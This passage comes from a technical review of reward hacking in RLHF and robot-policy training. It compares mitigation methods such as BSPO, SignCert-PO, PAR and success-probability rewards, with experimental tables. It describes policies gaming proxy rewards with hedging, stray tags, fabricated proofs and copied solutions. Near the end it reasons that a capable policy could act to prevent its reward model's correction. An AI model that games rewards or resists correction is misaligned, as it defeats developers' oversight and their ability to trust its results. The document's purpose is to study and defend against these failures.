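The policy therefore learns to avoid unsupported tokens, while the rule does not change the reward for supported ones. Dai and colleagues prove that, under exact optimisation, the policy improves steadily until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens. A neural network gives every token a nonzero probability, so an implementation needs a cut-off below which tokens count as unsupported.

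Dai and colleagues found that the reward model was more reliable on responses that contained only supported tokens. When they compared the policy's responses with the starting model's, the proxy agreed with the gold model 75.9% of the time for these responses and 58.1% of the time for the others. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against proxies of three sizes. The gold reward rose throughout training with their method, BSPO, but most alternatives, including ensembles, over-optimised. BSPO also avoided over-optimisation at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty had begun to get worse.

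The reward model can still give the wrong score to words that its training data supports. If people preferred flattering answers in that data, flattering words are supported and keep their full reward. The method also assumes that prompts resemble those in the data, because an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported response.

### Avoiding steep peaks in the reward

Ackermann and colleagues look for errors in the shape of the reward. If true quality changes gradually between similar responses, a sudden jump in score is probably a mistake. They therefore maximise

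J − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reward rises by one point over a distance of 0.1. The slope is about 10, so the penalty on the way up is about 100γ. If the same rise is spread over a distance of 1, the penalty is about γ. At γ = 0.02, the narrow peak costs two points to climb and the broad one costs 0.02.

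Calculating the penalty's effect exactly would take a lot of computation, so training estimates it by taking a small trial step along the gradient, computing the gradient again and using the difference between the two gradients. In one experiment, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the responses.

In the arithmetic experiments, this gradient regularisation raised accuracy to 56.2% with the exact checker and 67.8% with the judge, more than a KL penalty or no penalty did. With a smaller policy and the judge, the unregularised policy learned to add stray brackets and new HTML tags, and the gradient's size rose as true accuracy fell. A developer could watch for such a rise without labels. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter policy trained with gradient regularisation won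 59.2% of comparisons with reference answers, compared with 52.8% under a KL penalty.

A related method keeps the KL penalty but periodically resets the frozen copy to the current policy. On Reddit summaries, this raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. In theory, repeated resets have the same optimum as a weaker penalty, but no weaker penalty matched the result. Ackermann and colleagues think the benefit comes from training long enough between resets for the gradient to shrink. As the gradient shrank, the reward model also became more accurate on the policy's responses.

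Their theory assumes continuous actions and a true reward without sudden jumps. In arithmetic, changing one digit can make a right answer wrong, so a steep change in reward can be correct. They also warn that the penalty could favour a broad but incorrect peak in the reward. They didn't observe this, but a reward that gives every polished answer a high score could plausibly have such a peak.

### Updates that could change sign

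Ono and colleagues ask how far the reward model would have to change to reverse the sign of a response's advantage. Their answer uses the last layer, which multiplies a list of features h by a list of weights. For response j in a group,

Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − mean h‖

Here Aⱼ is the advantage without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and Δⱼ is the smallest change in the weights that could bring Aⱼ to zero. Training then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ, where ε is the size of error to guard against.

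For example, two responses might both have an advantage of 0.5, with one at a distance of 1 from the group's average features and the other at 10. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the first response keeps 80% of its advantage, while the second has its advantage multiplied by −1. The method, called SignCert-PO, therefore reverses the most fragile updates instead of discarding them. Developers set ε by choosing what share of updates to reverse, which was 40% in one experiment.

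Ono and colleagues compared several methods by how often a gold model preferred the policy's response to a human-written one. The methods included an ensemble of three smaller reward models with a penalty for disagreement, and AdvPO, the single-model uncertainty method described in the previous section.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
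| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting policy | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

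SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings, though by small margins in some. BSPO's results were much less consistent than in Dai and colleagues' experiments, and it did worse than plain Dr. GRPO on summaries with the two larger policies. Some of the ensemble and BSPO figures come from a single run. Ono and colleagues chose every method's hyperparameters by gold win rate, which a developer without a measure of true performance wouldn't have.

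With Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO finished with a higher gold reward than Dr. GRPO had at its peak, so even perfectly timed early stopping wouldn't have let Dr. GRPO match it. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty, because its gold reward also collapsed at β = 0.001. It helped most when the reward model had little training data. It can't detect when the reward model is confidently wrong, because a greatly overrated response can have a large advantage, whose sign is hard to reverse.

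### Capping the score

A developer can also change the score before training uses it. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, found that lowering a ceiling on the reward had much the same effect as strengthening the KL penalty, with a lower proxy reward and a higher win rate. Their preferred method, PAR, replaces the score r with

σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of a reference response from the starting policy and σ is the logistic function. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the probability that the reward model prefers the new response to the reference. Going from level with the reference to two points ahead raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.88. Going from four points ahead to six raises it only from 0.982 to 0.998, so very high scores bring little extra gain.

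Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and measured its win rate against the starting policy, adjusted for response length.

| Reward used in training | Limits on the reward | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original score | None | 0.1% |
| Score standardised by running mean and deviation | None | 0.0% |
| Score clipped to one deviation from the running mean | Move with the scores | 0.0% |
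| Logarithm of a logistic function | Upper limit only | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 0 to 1 | 67.0% |
| PAR | 0 to 1 | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because its limits rose along with the policy's scores. The table compares policies after a full pass through the data, when those trained on the original score had already collapsed. PAR's main benefit is that it keeps the policy good for longer, so the choice of when to stop training matters less. It did little to improve the best version reached during training. The win rate was still high when the reward levelled off, so Fu and colleagues suggest stopping at that plateau.

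PAR also made less difference with GRPO. Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR mainly helps PPO's value network, which GRPO doesn't have. GRPO may also undo PAR's compression when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, since a group of two responses with rewards of 0.982 and 0.998 would get advantages of −1 and +1.

### Treating near-equal scores as ties

Many prompts have several equally good answers, but a reward model rarely scores them equally. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a prompt that asks for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. One public reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. Jack Sock, who didn't win, scored higher than Farah, at −18.8. A policy can learn from such differences even when they have nothing to do with quality.

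Viswanathan and colleagues therefore measure two things, counting any gap of at most ε as a tie:

Discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that a is better)

Specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given that a and b are equally good)

If scores within ε of each other are treated as equal, a larger ε makes fewer false distinctions between answers of equal quality but misses more real differences. Suppose answers are either good or bad, and the reward model's errors are spread evenly over a range as wide as the gap between the two average scores. With ε at two-thirds of that gap, specificity is 89%, so 11% of equal-quality pairs are falsely distinguished. Discriminative ability, the share of real differences detected, is 78%. No other ε gives a higher average of specificity and discriminative ability. A single cut-off halfway between the average good and bad scores would raise both to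 100%, but a developer doesn't know where that is.

Reward clustering uses the reward model's uncertainty to decide which responses to group together. It scores each response four times, randomly switching off 2% of the network's units each time, and uses the spread of the scores to estimate the probability that two responses' true scores are within Δ of each other. It groups responses when this probability is high enough for every pair, then replaces their scores with the group's rank. For example, suppose Δ is 10, the required probability is 0.8, and each score has a standard deviation of 3. Two responses scored 6 points apart have a 0.83 probability of being within Δ, so they can share a group. At 8 points apart, the probability is 0.68, which is too low.

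The table shows the trade-off for four public reward models on prompts with several correct answers.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% |

The drop is larger under a stricter test that requires every correct answer to outscore every wrong one. With GRM, the share of prompts that passed fell from 83.3% to 35.3%.

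To see how this affects training, Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models that mostly favoured following instructions but also favoured hedging words such as "possibly". When 20% of the comparisons rewarded hedging, a policy trained on the original scores hedged heavily and followed instructions less well. Clustering reduced both problems. Clipping extreme scores worked well at 10% but failed badly at 20%.

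They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on the four public reward models. Clustering improved 10 of 24 results by more than one standard deviation and worsened none by that much, though one standard deviation is a lenient threshold with only three runs per setting. In one setting, average accuracy on mathematics fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because a single run failed. Some of the gains only limited the damage from training. With ArmoRM and a strong KL penalty, clustering raised accuracy from 20.8% to 45.1%, still below the untrained model's 47.2%.

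If the eight robot rollouts in the earlier example score 0.951 or 0.950 at random, rounding to two decimal places merges the scores into one value and stops the policy from drifting. But if successes score 0.951 and failures 0.950, the same rounding removes the only information about the task, which GRPO could otherwise have used. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that merging scores may slow learning.

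### Rewards that ignore the outcome

None of these methods can add information about success that the reward lacks. Suppose successes and failures on a given task have the same distribution of scores. In the exponential tilt from an earlier section, the average of exp(r/β) is then the same for both, so the best policy succeeds exactly as often as the starting policy. If the starting policy succeeds 30% of the time, so does the best policy at every β. Capping or rounding the scores doesn't help, because applying the same function to two identical distributions leaves them identical.

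*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that receive the same score. A KL penalty or early stopping can limit random drift between them, but neither steers the policy towards the valid proof. Gradient regularisation doesn't either, because a constant reward has no gradient to penalise.

BSPO and SignCert-PO use some extra information that lets them lower the reward for unfamiliar or unusual responses. This would help if most failures looked unusual. But a fabricated proof written in ordinary mathematical language could keep its full score, and a valid proof with an unfamiliar step could lose some of its reward.

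## Tying rewards to verified success

A reward that ignores outcomes can only improve if it receives new information about them. That information has to come from something that observed the result, such as a person watching a robot, a simulator's record of where each object ended up, or a program's tests. Success grounding, which is not a standard term, describes methods that make a learned reward depend on these verified outcomes.

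Developers can tie rewards to verified outcomes in four ways. They can add failed attempts to the reward model's training data. They can train the model to predict success instead of progress. They can let the outcome, or a stricter test of it, determine the final score. Or they can label the policy's new attempts during training and update the reward model on them. Some methods from earlier sections use verified outcomes. CureWM executed altered demonstrations to find out which failed, *Trusting Imagined Futures* trained its auditor on real executions, and Demo2Reward used labelled moments of completion to choose a judge's instruction. The re-rendered reward for the drawer task is not one of these methods, because it uses no outcome labels.

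### Turning successes into failures

Robot datasets contain few failures, so Lee and colleagues created failure examples from successful ones for RoboReward, a dataset released in January 2026 with two reward models of the same name. One method pairs a video with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove shows partial progress at placing the pepper on a shelf and no progress at cleaning the pot. A vision-language model describes the video, and a language model proposes instructions for which the video should score from 1 (no success) to 4 (one minor requirement missed). GPT-5 mini then rejects examples whose score looks wrong. Another method cuts the video off early and leaves the instruction unchanged.

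With the original successes and the human-scored rollouts from RoboArena, this gave 45,072 examples for training, 6,232 for validation and 2,831 for testing. People checked every test example, but only GPT-5 mini checked the artificial failures in the training set.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models of 4 and 8 billion parameters to score each attempt from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning cut the larger model's average error from 0.892 to 0.665 points, the lowest among 22 models. GPT-5 mini came second at 0.691, but it had an advantage because it had filtered the test examples and the people who checked them could see its reasoning.

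The table shows what the artificial failures contributed to the smaller model.

| Training data | Average error, whole benchmark | Average error, RoboArena only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training on artificial failures cut the overall error by more than 40%. But nearly all the benchmark's subsets contain artificial failures made in the same way, which favours a model trained on them. Training on artificial failures made no difference on RoboArena, where real policies produced the failures. All three versions had also trained on other RoboArena rollouts, so this result doesn't show whether artificial failures help with a robot that has no recorded real failures.

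The earlier example of the dropped cup suggests why the benefit might be limited. A shortened video ends with the arm in mid-motion, so a model that scores only the arm's movement will still score it correctly. Changing the instruction forces the model to take the instruction into account, but the video still shows some task done flawlessly. Neither technique produces a video in which the arm finishes its motion without the cup.

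Lee and colleagues then trained policies on a real WidowX arm and ran 20 test trials for each result. The human reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and the two models gave scores from 1 to 5. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google model trained to reason about robots.

| Reward used in training | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
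| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

Both models still rewarded some failures. Gemini once gave full marks when a drawer had stayed shut, and once when the gripper was still holding a monkey above the towel. In its own experiments, *Robometer* found that RoboReward often gave the maximum score when a robot picked up the wrong object. RoboReward also kept its score high after a robot dropped a marker.

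The prompt that generates the artificial failures may be part of the reason. For scores of 3 and 4, it requires the new instruction to name the same target object as the original, and it specifically rules out changing a cabinet to its upper door. The right action on a neighbouring object can therefore appear only among the lowest-scored examples, which the prompt illustrates with a robot handling a completely different object. As a result, the model gets little training in distinguishing neighbouring drawers.

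### Comparing failures with successes

Real failures are hard to use in a progress model because it is unclear what progress score to give an attempt that advances, slips and advances again. *Robometer*, from March 2026, avoids this problem by comparing attempts. The model is given an instruction and two videos, and predicts which video follows the instruction better. The pairs include a success and a failure at the same task, a video of the instructed task and one of a different task, and a video played forwards and one that partly rewinds. Every video has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue.

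Training adds up three losses, one each for the comparison, progress and success. A failed attempt without a progress label has no progress target, but it still affects the progress score indirectly because all three outputs share one network.

The dataset holds 1,059,370 recordings from 21 kinds of robot. About 140,000 of them, or 13%, come from sources that mix good and bad attempts, and nearly three-quarters of those are simulated. The next table shows the effect of adding comparisons and failures, measured on real recordings from three institutions that supplied no training data. Kendall's τ here covers the ranking of successful, partly successful and failed attempts.

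| Training | Correlation of score with time | Kendall's τ | Success score minus failure score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons, no failures | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The gap between successes and failures quadrupled while the correlation with time hardly changed, which is further evidence that frame order is a poor test. Most of the improvement came from rewound videos and mismatched tasks, before the model had seen any failed attempts. In simulation, failed attempts helped more, raising the gap from 0.22 to 0.46. However, the simulated failures in both training and testing came from adding random noise to recorded actions, so the test failures resembled those the model had trained on.

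The training method and the data both matter. The better of the two RoboReward models had a τ of 0.50, while Robometer had a τ of 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data and 0.64 when trained on its own. Training on failures from the robot's own setting can help further. Fine-tuning on 11,000 recordings of failures and corrections raised Robometer's success-failure gap on that dataset from 0.14 to 0.30.

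Using Robometer as the reward model raised a real Franka arm's success rate at putting a bowl on a table from 20% to 85%, while success reached 55% with the smaller RoboReward model. On a two-stage task with a pot and its lid, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Each figure comes from 20 trials. The reward model also decided when an attempt had succeeded, so a high score for the wrong object both rewarded the attempt and ended it early.

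This seems hard to reconcile with *CriticHack*, in which Robometer scored pulling the wrong drawer almost as highly as opening the right one. The mismatched pairs may explain this, because they combine videos with different instructions from anywhere in the dataset, and the scene alone will often show which video fits. A model can learn from these pairs that a video of a drawer doesn't match an instruction about a cup without learning to distinguish the middle drawer from the upper one. *Robometer* itself warns that the model may miss rare kinds of failure and can't detect a weak grip until the consequences are visible.

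### Predicting success instead of progress

Adding failures to a progress model still leaves the question of what progress means in a failed attempt. The September 2026 model of Wu and colleagues, called eVTA₀, predicts something that has a definite value in every attempt:

V(t) = P(the attempt will succeed | everything observed up to frame t)

Suppose a policy makes 100 attempts to put a cup on a plate. It grasps the cup in 80 of them, gets it above the plate in 66 and succeeds in 60. It never recovers from a drop. The table shows one of the six attempts in which the cup gets above the plate and then falls beside it. It includes invented scores from a progress model that tracks the arm.

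| Moment | Progress score | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.00 | 60/100 = 0.60 |
| Cup in the gripper | 0.40 | 60/80 = 0.75 |
| Cup above the plate | 0.80 | 60/66 = 0.91 |
| Cup falls beside the plate | 0.85 | 0 |
| Arm finishes its motion | 1.00 | 0 |

The score of 0.91 just before the drop is reasonable because most attempts that get that far succeed. The fall from 0.91 to 0 marks when this attempt went wrong.

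Nobody has to label the intermediate frames. At the last frame, the training target is the outcome, 1 or 0. At every earlier frame, the target is the estimate that a slowly updated copy of the model gives at the next frame. This works because the chance of success at one frame equals the average of the possible chances at the next. In the example, of the 80 attempts that grasp the cup, 66 move to a 0.91 chance of success and the other 14 drop to 0, which averages 0.75. Wu and colleagues prove that exact regression on these targets recovers the true probabilities. The real model only approximates them, and its input is a window of recent frames instead of the whole attempt, so an early collision can fall outside the window.

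During policy training, the reward at each frame is V(t) − 1. Without the subtraction, positive scores would add up over time and reward the policy for taking longer. But if a failed attempt can end early, subtracting 1 gives the policy an incentive to end attempts sooner, even by failing. A failure that stops after 10 frames with V at 0 loses 10 points, while a success that takes 50 frames with V averaging 0.7 loses 15. Developers therefore need to ensure that only success or a time limit ends an attempt, or add a large enough reward for success at the end.

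On the simulated LIBERO tasks, policies trained with eVTA₀ succeeded 5.4% to 13.8% more often than the starting policies. eVTA₀ had the best average result of the rewards tested.

Success probability has weaknesses that progress does not. If the policy never succeeds, every target is 0 and the model learns nothing that could guide the policy, whereas even a crude progress score can reward moving towards the cup. The probabilities are also specific to one policy. If a later policy learns to pick up a dropped cup, the target of 0 after a drop becomes too low.

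### Demanding more confidence before accepting

Developers can also leave the reward model as it is and require stronger evidence before they count an attempt as a success. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *VLAW* when they trained a robot policy on imagined attempts. They collected 50 real attempts for each of five kinds of task, such as wiping a whiteboard or scooping snacks into a bowl. They used these to fine-tune a world model and a 4-billion-parameter judge, then generated 500 imagined attempts per task. They trained the policy to imitate the real successes and the imagined attempts the judge accepted. They ran this cycle twice.

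When asked for a plain yes or no, the judge accepted too many failed attempts. The researchers therefore accepted an attempt only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. They compared both rules with human labels on 40 attempts.

| | Plain yes or no | "Yes" above 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successes accepted | 15 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Failures accepted | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Share of accepted attempts that succeeded | 65% | 83% |

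At these rates, the plain rule would keep about 288 of 500 imagined attempts, including 100 failures. The threshold would keep 150, including 25 failures. It throws away more than half of the successes, but this does little harm because imagined attempts are easy to generate and the policy only imitates the ones that are kept. Rejecting a success would do more harm in reinforcement learning that compares attempts, where the rejected success can get a negative advantage. The sample is also small, and two errors in 18 are compatible with a true false-positive rate anywhere from about 1% to 35%.

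The better world model probably mattered more than the threshold. In 50 short clips of the robot handling an object, a world model fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations showed success for 11 of 20 real failures. After it was also trained on the policy's own attempts, it showed success for only 1 of 20. The formula from the section on predicted futures, (p − q)(s − f), gives the difference between the acceptance rates of real successes and real failures. A rough calculation combining these two small samples puts that difference at 0.09 with the weaker world model and the plain rule, and at 0.28 with both improvements. The better world model slightly more than doubles the difference, and the threshold increases it by less than half.

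Average success rose from 46.0% to 86.8% over the two rounds, compared with 75.2% for a policy that imitated only its real successes. Guo and colleagues didn't report a policy trained with the plain rule, so it isn't clear how much of the 11.6-point difference between the two policies came from the threshold.

### Putting the test result first

A threshold still relies on the judge to decide what succeeded. In software, tests can decide, and the learned score can be left to rank the attempts that the tests treat alike. Shum and colleagues had already got their best results by combining a judge with tests. An October 2026 method called Behavioral Self-Rewarding sets a strict rule for the combination. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, calculate the reward as

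Tests pass: R = 1 + a₁q

Tests fail: R = a₀q

Here q is a ranking score between −1 and 1, and a₁ and a₀ set how much it counts for passing and failing runs, respectively. The lowest possible reward for a passing run is 1 − a₁, and the highest for a failing run is a₀. If a₀ + a₁ is less than 1, every passing run earns a higher reward than every failing one. If both were 0.6, a highly ranked failing run could earn 0.6 and a low-ranked passing run only 0.4.

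The policy itself supplies the rankings. After a batch of runs, it compares pairs of runs with the same test result, picks the better one and grades the strength of its preference. For failed runs, it looks for useful steps, such as finding the right part of the code. It can see a correct solution while judging, but not while working on the task. A Bradley-Terry model turns its choices into scores, and the method sets q to zero for runs close to the group's average. The main experiments used a₀ = 0.15 and a₁ = 0, so the rankings affected only failed runs.

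Suppose two of six runs pass, and the four failures have Bradley-Terry scores of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The standard deviation of these scores is 1.29. The middle two are within half a standard deviation of the average, so their q is 0, while the highest and lowest get 1 and −1. The table gives the resulting rewards and GRPO's advantages. The last column shows what the advantages would be if the group contained only the four failures.

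| Run | Advantage, tests only | Reward with ranking | Advantage with ranking | Advantage if no run had passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two passing runs | +1.41 | 1.00 | +1.39 | – |
| Best failure | −0.71 | 0.15 | −0.38 | +1.41 |
| Two middle failures | −0.71 | 0.00 | −0.70 | 0 |
| Worst failure | −0.71 | −0.15 | −1.01 | −1.41 |

When some runs pass, the ranking changes only how strongly training discourages each failure. When every run fails, tests alone would give no signal, so the whole update depends on the ranking. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the best failure's advantage is then as large as a passing run's would be under tests alone. Ranking successes above failures has no effect in such a group, so a policy could learn to produce failures that look like careful work. Subtracting the average reward of the other runs without dividing would give the best failure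 an advantage of only 0.20.

The method helped a little. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 34.7% of the tasks after 400 training steps, compared with 32.1% when trained using tests alone. A 32-billion-parameter model improved from 34.4% to 35.5% after 270 steps. Random scores of the same size didn't produce these gains, so the rankings evidently contain some information. But the reported standard deviations, about one percentage point, come from repeated tests of the same trained model, so they leave out differences between training runs.

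### Labelling the policy's new attempts

The earlier retraining experiments used new comparisons, but developers can also update a reward model with verified outcomes from the policy's latest attempts. eVTA₀ does this in a loop. The policy makes a batch of attempts, their outcomes update the success probabilities, and the new probabilities train the policy. On real robots, this raised overall success by 20% to 26% over the starting policies. Under conditions unlike those in the training data, the gain was 35% to 36%, and the policies did 15% to 20% better than with a fixed reward model.

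Updating the reward model corrects a fault only after it has occurred. Suppose the policy has found a way to fool the reward model and uses it in 2% of attempts. A developer who labels 50 random attempts has a 36% chance of missing it. If training rewards the trick until it appears in 20% of attempts, another random 50 will almost certainly include an example. Labelling the highest-scoring attempts first would find it sooner, because false positives are concentrated among them.

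McKinney and colleagues found that a reward model updated in this way may fail to train a new policy, so a developer who plans to reuse the model should keep the old failures in its data.

### When a correction comes too late

Relying on updates has a more basic problem, even if the outcome labels are perfect. A capable policy might not need to try a behaviour to discover it. If it can predict the results of its actions, it can search for a plan that the current reward model would score very highly, including plans far outside the training data. The label arrives only after the policy has carried out the plan. If the result is a spilled cup, the developer can reset the scene and update the reward model, but an update is useless if the result is catastrophic and can't be undone.

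Such a policy might also predict the update. A corrected reward model would give the policy's preferred plan a low score, so the correction is a bad outcome by the current reward model's standard, and the policy would have a reason to prevent it.

The objection applies only if the policy can plan well beyond its experience, has enough access to do irreversible harm, and can find plans that the reward model badly overrates. Robot arms on a bench and coding agents in an isolated test environment don't normally have that much access, so the good results from updating in those settings are weak evidence of how well it would work in a system that does.

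Possible solutions involve checking a plan before the policy carries it out. A detector could penalise outcomes unlike any seen before, which is easier than scoring them correctly. But the policy would then search for plans that get past the detector, and the penalty would also block good new plans. Allowing only plans that people have approved in advance would be safer but would make the system much less useful.

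### What verification costs

People are the most reliable judges of outcomes for real robots, but they are slow. In the WidowX experiments, each training run lasted 6,000 steps with at most 70 steps per attempt, so using the human reward meant judging at least 85 attempts per task. *VLAW* needed 500 real attempts over its two rounds, and someone had to reset the scene and record the result for each one. These attempts let it generate 5,000 imagined ones. A simulator or a set of tests can check each extra outcome with little effort, but someone has to build it first.

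Verified successes can also be sparse. If a policy succeeds 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no success 66% of the time, and at 1% the figure is 92%. Partial credit from a learned model provides a reward when no attempt succeeds, but it may reward the wrong thing. The WidowX results suggest that a reward's accuracy can matter more than its detail. The policy for the monkey task started at 5% success, yet it learned best from a person who gave only 1 or 0, and less well from models that used a five-point scale. The training algorithm could reuse stored attempts, so it could learn more from each rare success than GRPO would.

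A final drawback is that a verified outcome covers only what the verifier checks. Software tests can miss a copied solution, as an earlier section described, and a reward that puts the test result first would then rank that copy above every honest attempt that failed. Checks on robot tasks have similar gaps. In *VLAW*, an attempt at scooping snacks counts as a success if enough of them reach the bowl and most of what the robot moved ends up inside. A policy trained on that outcome could spill nearly half of the snacks it moves every time and still get the full reward.
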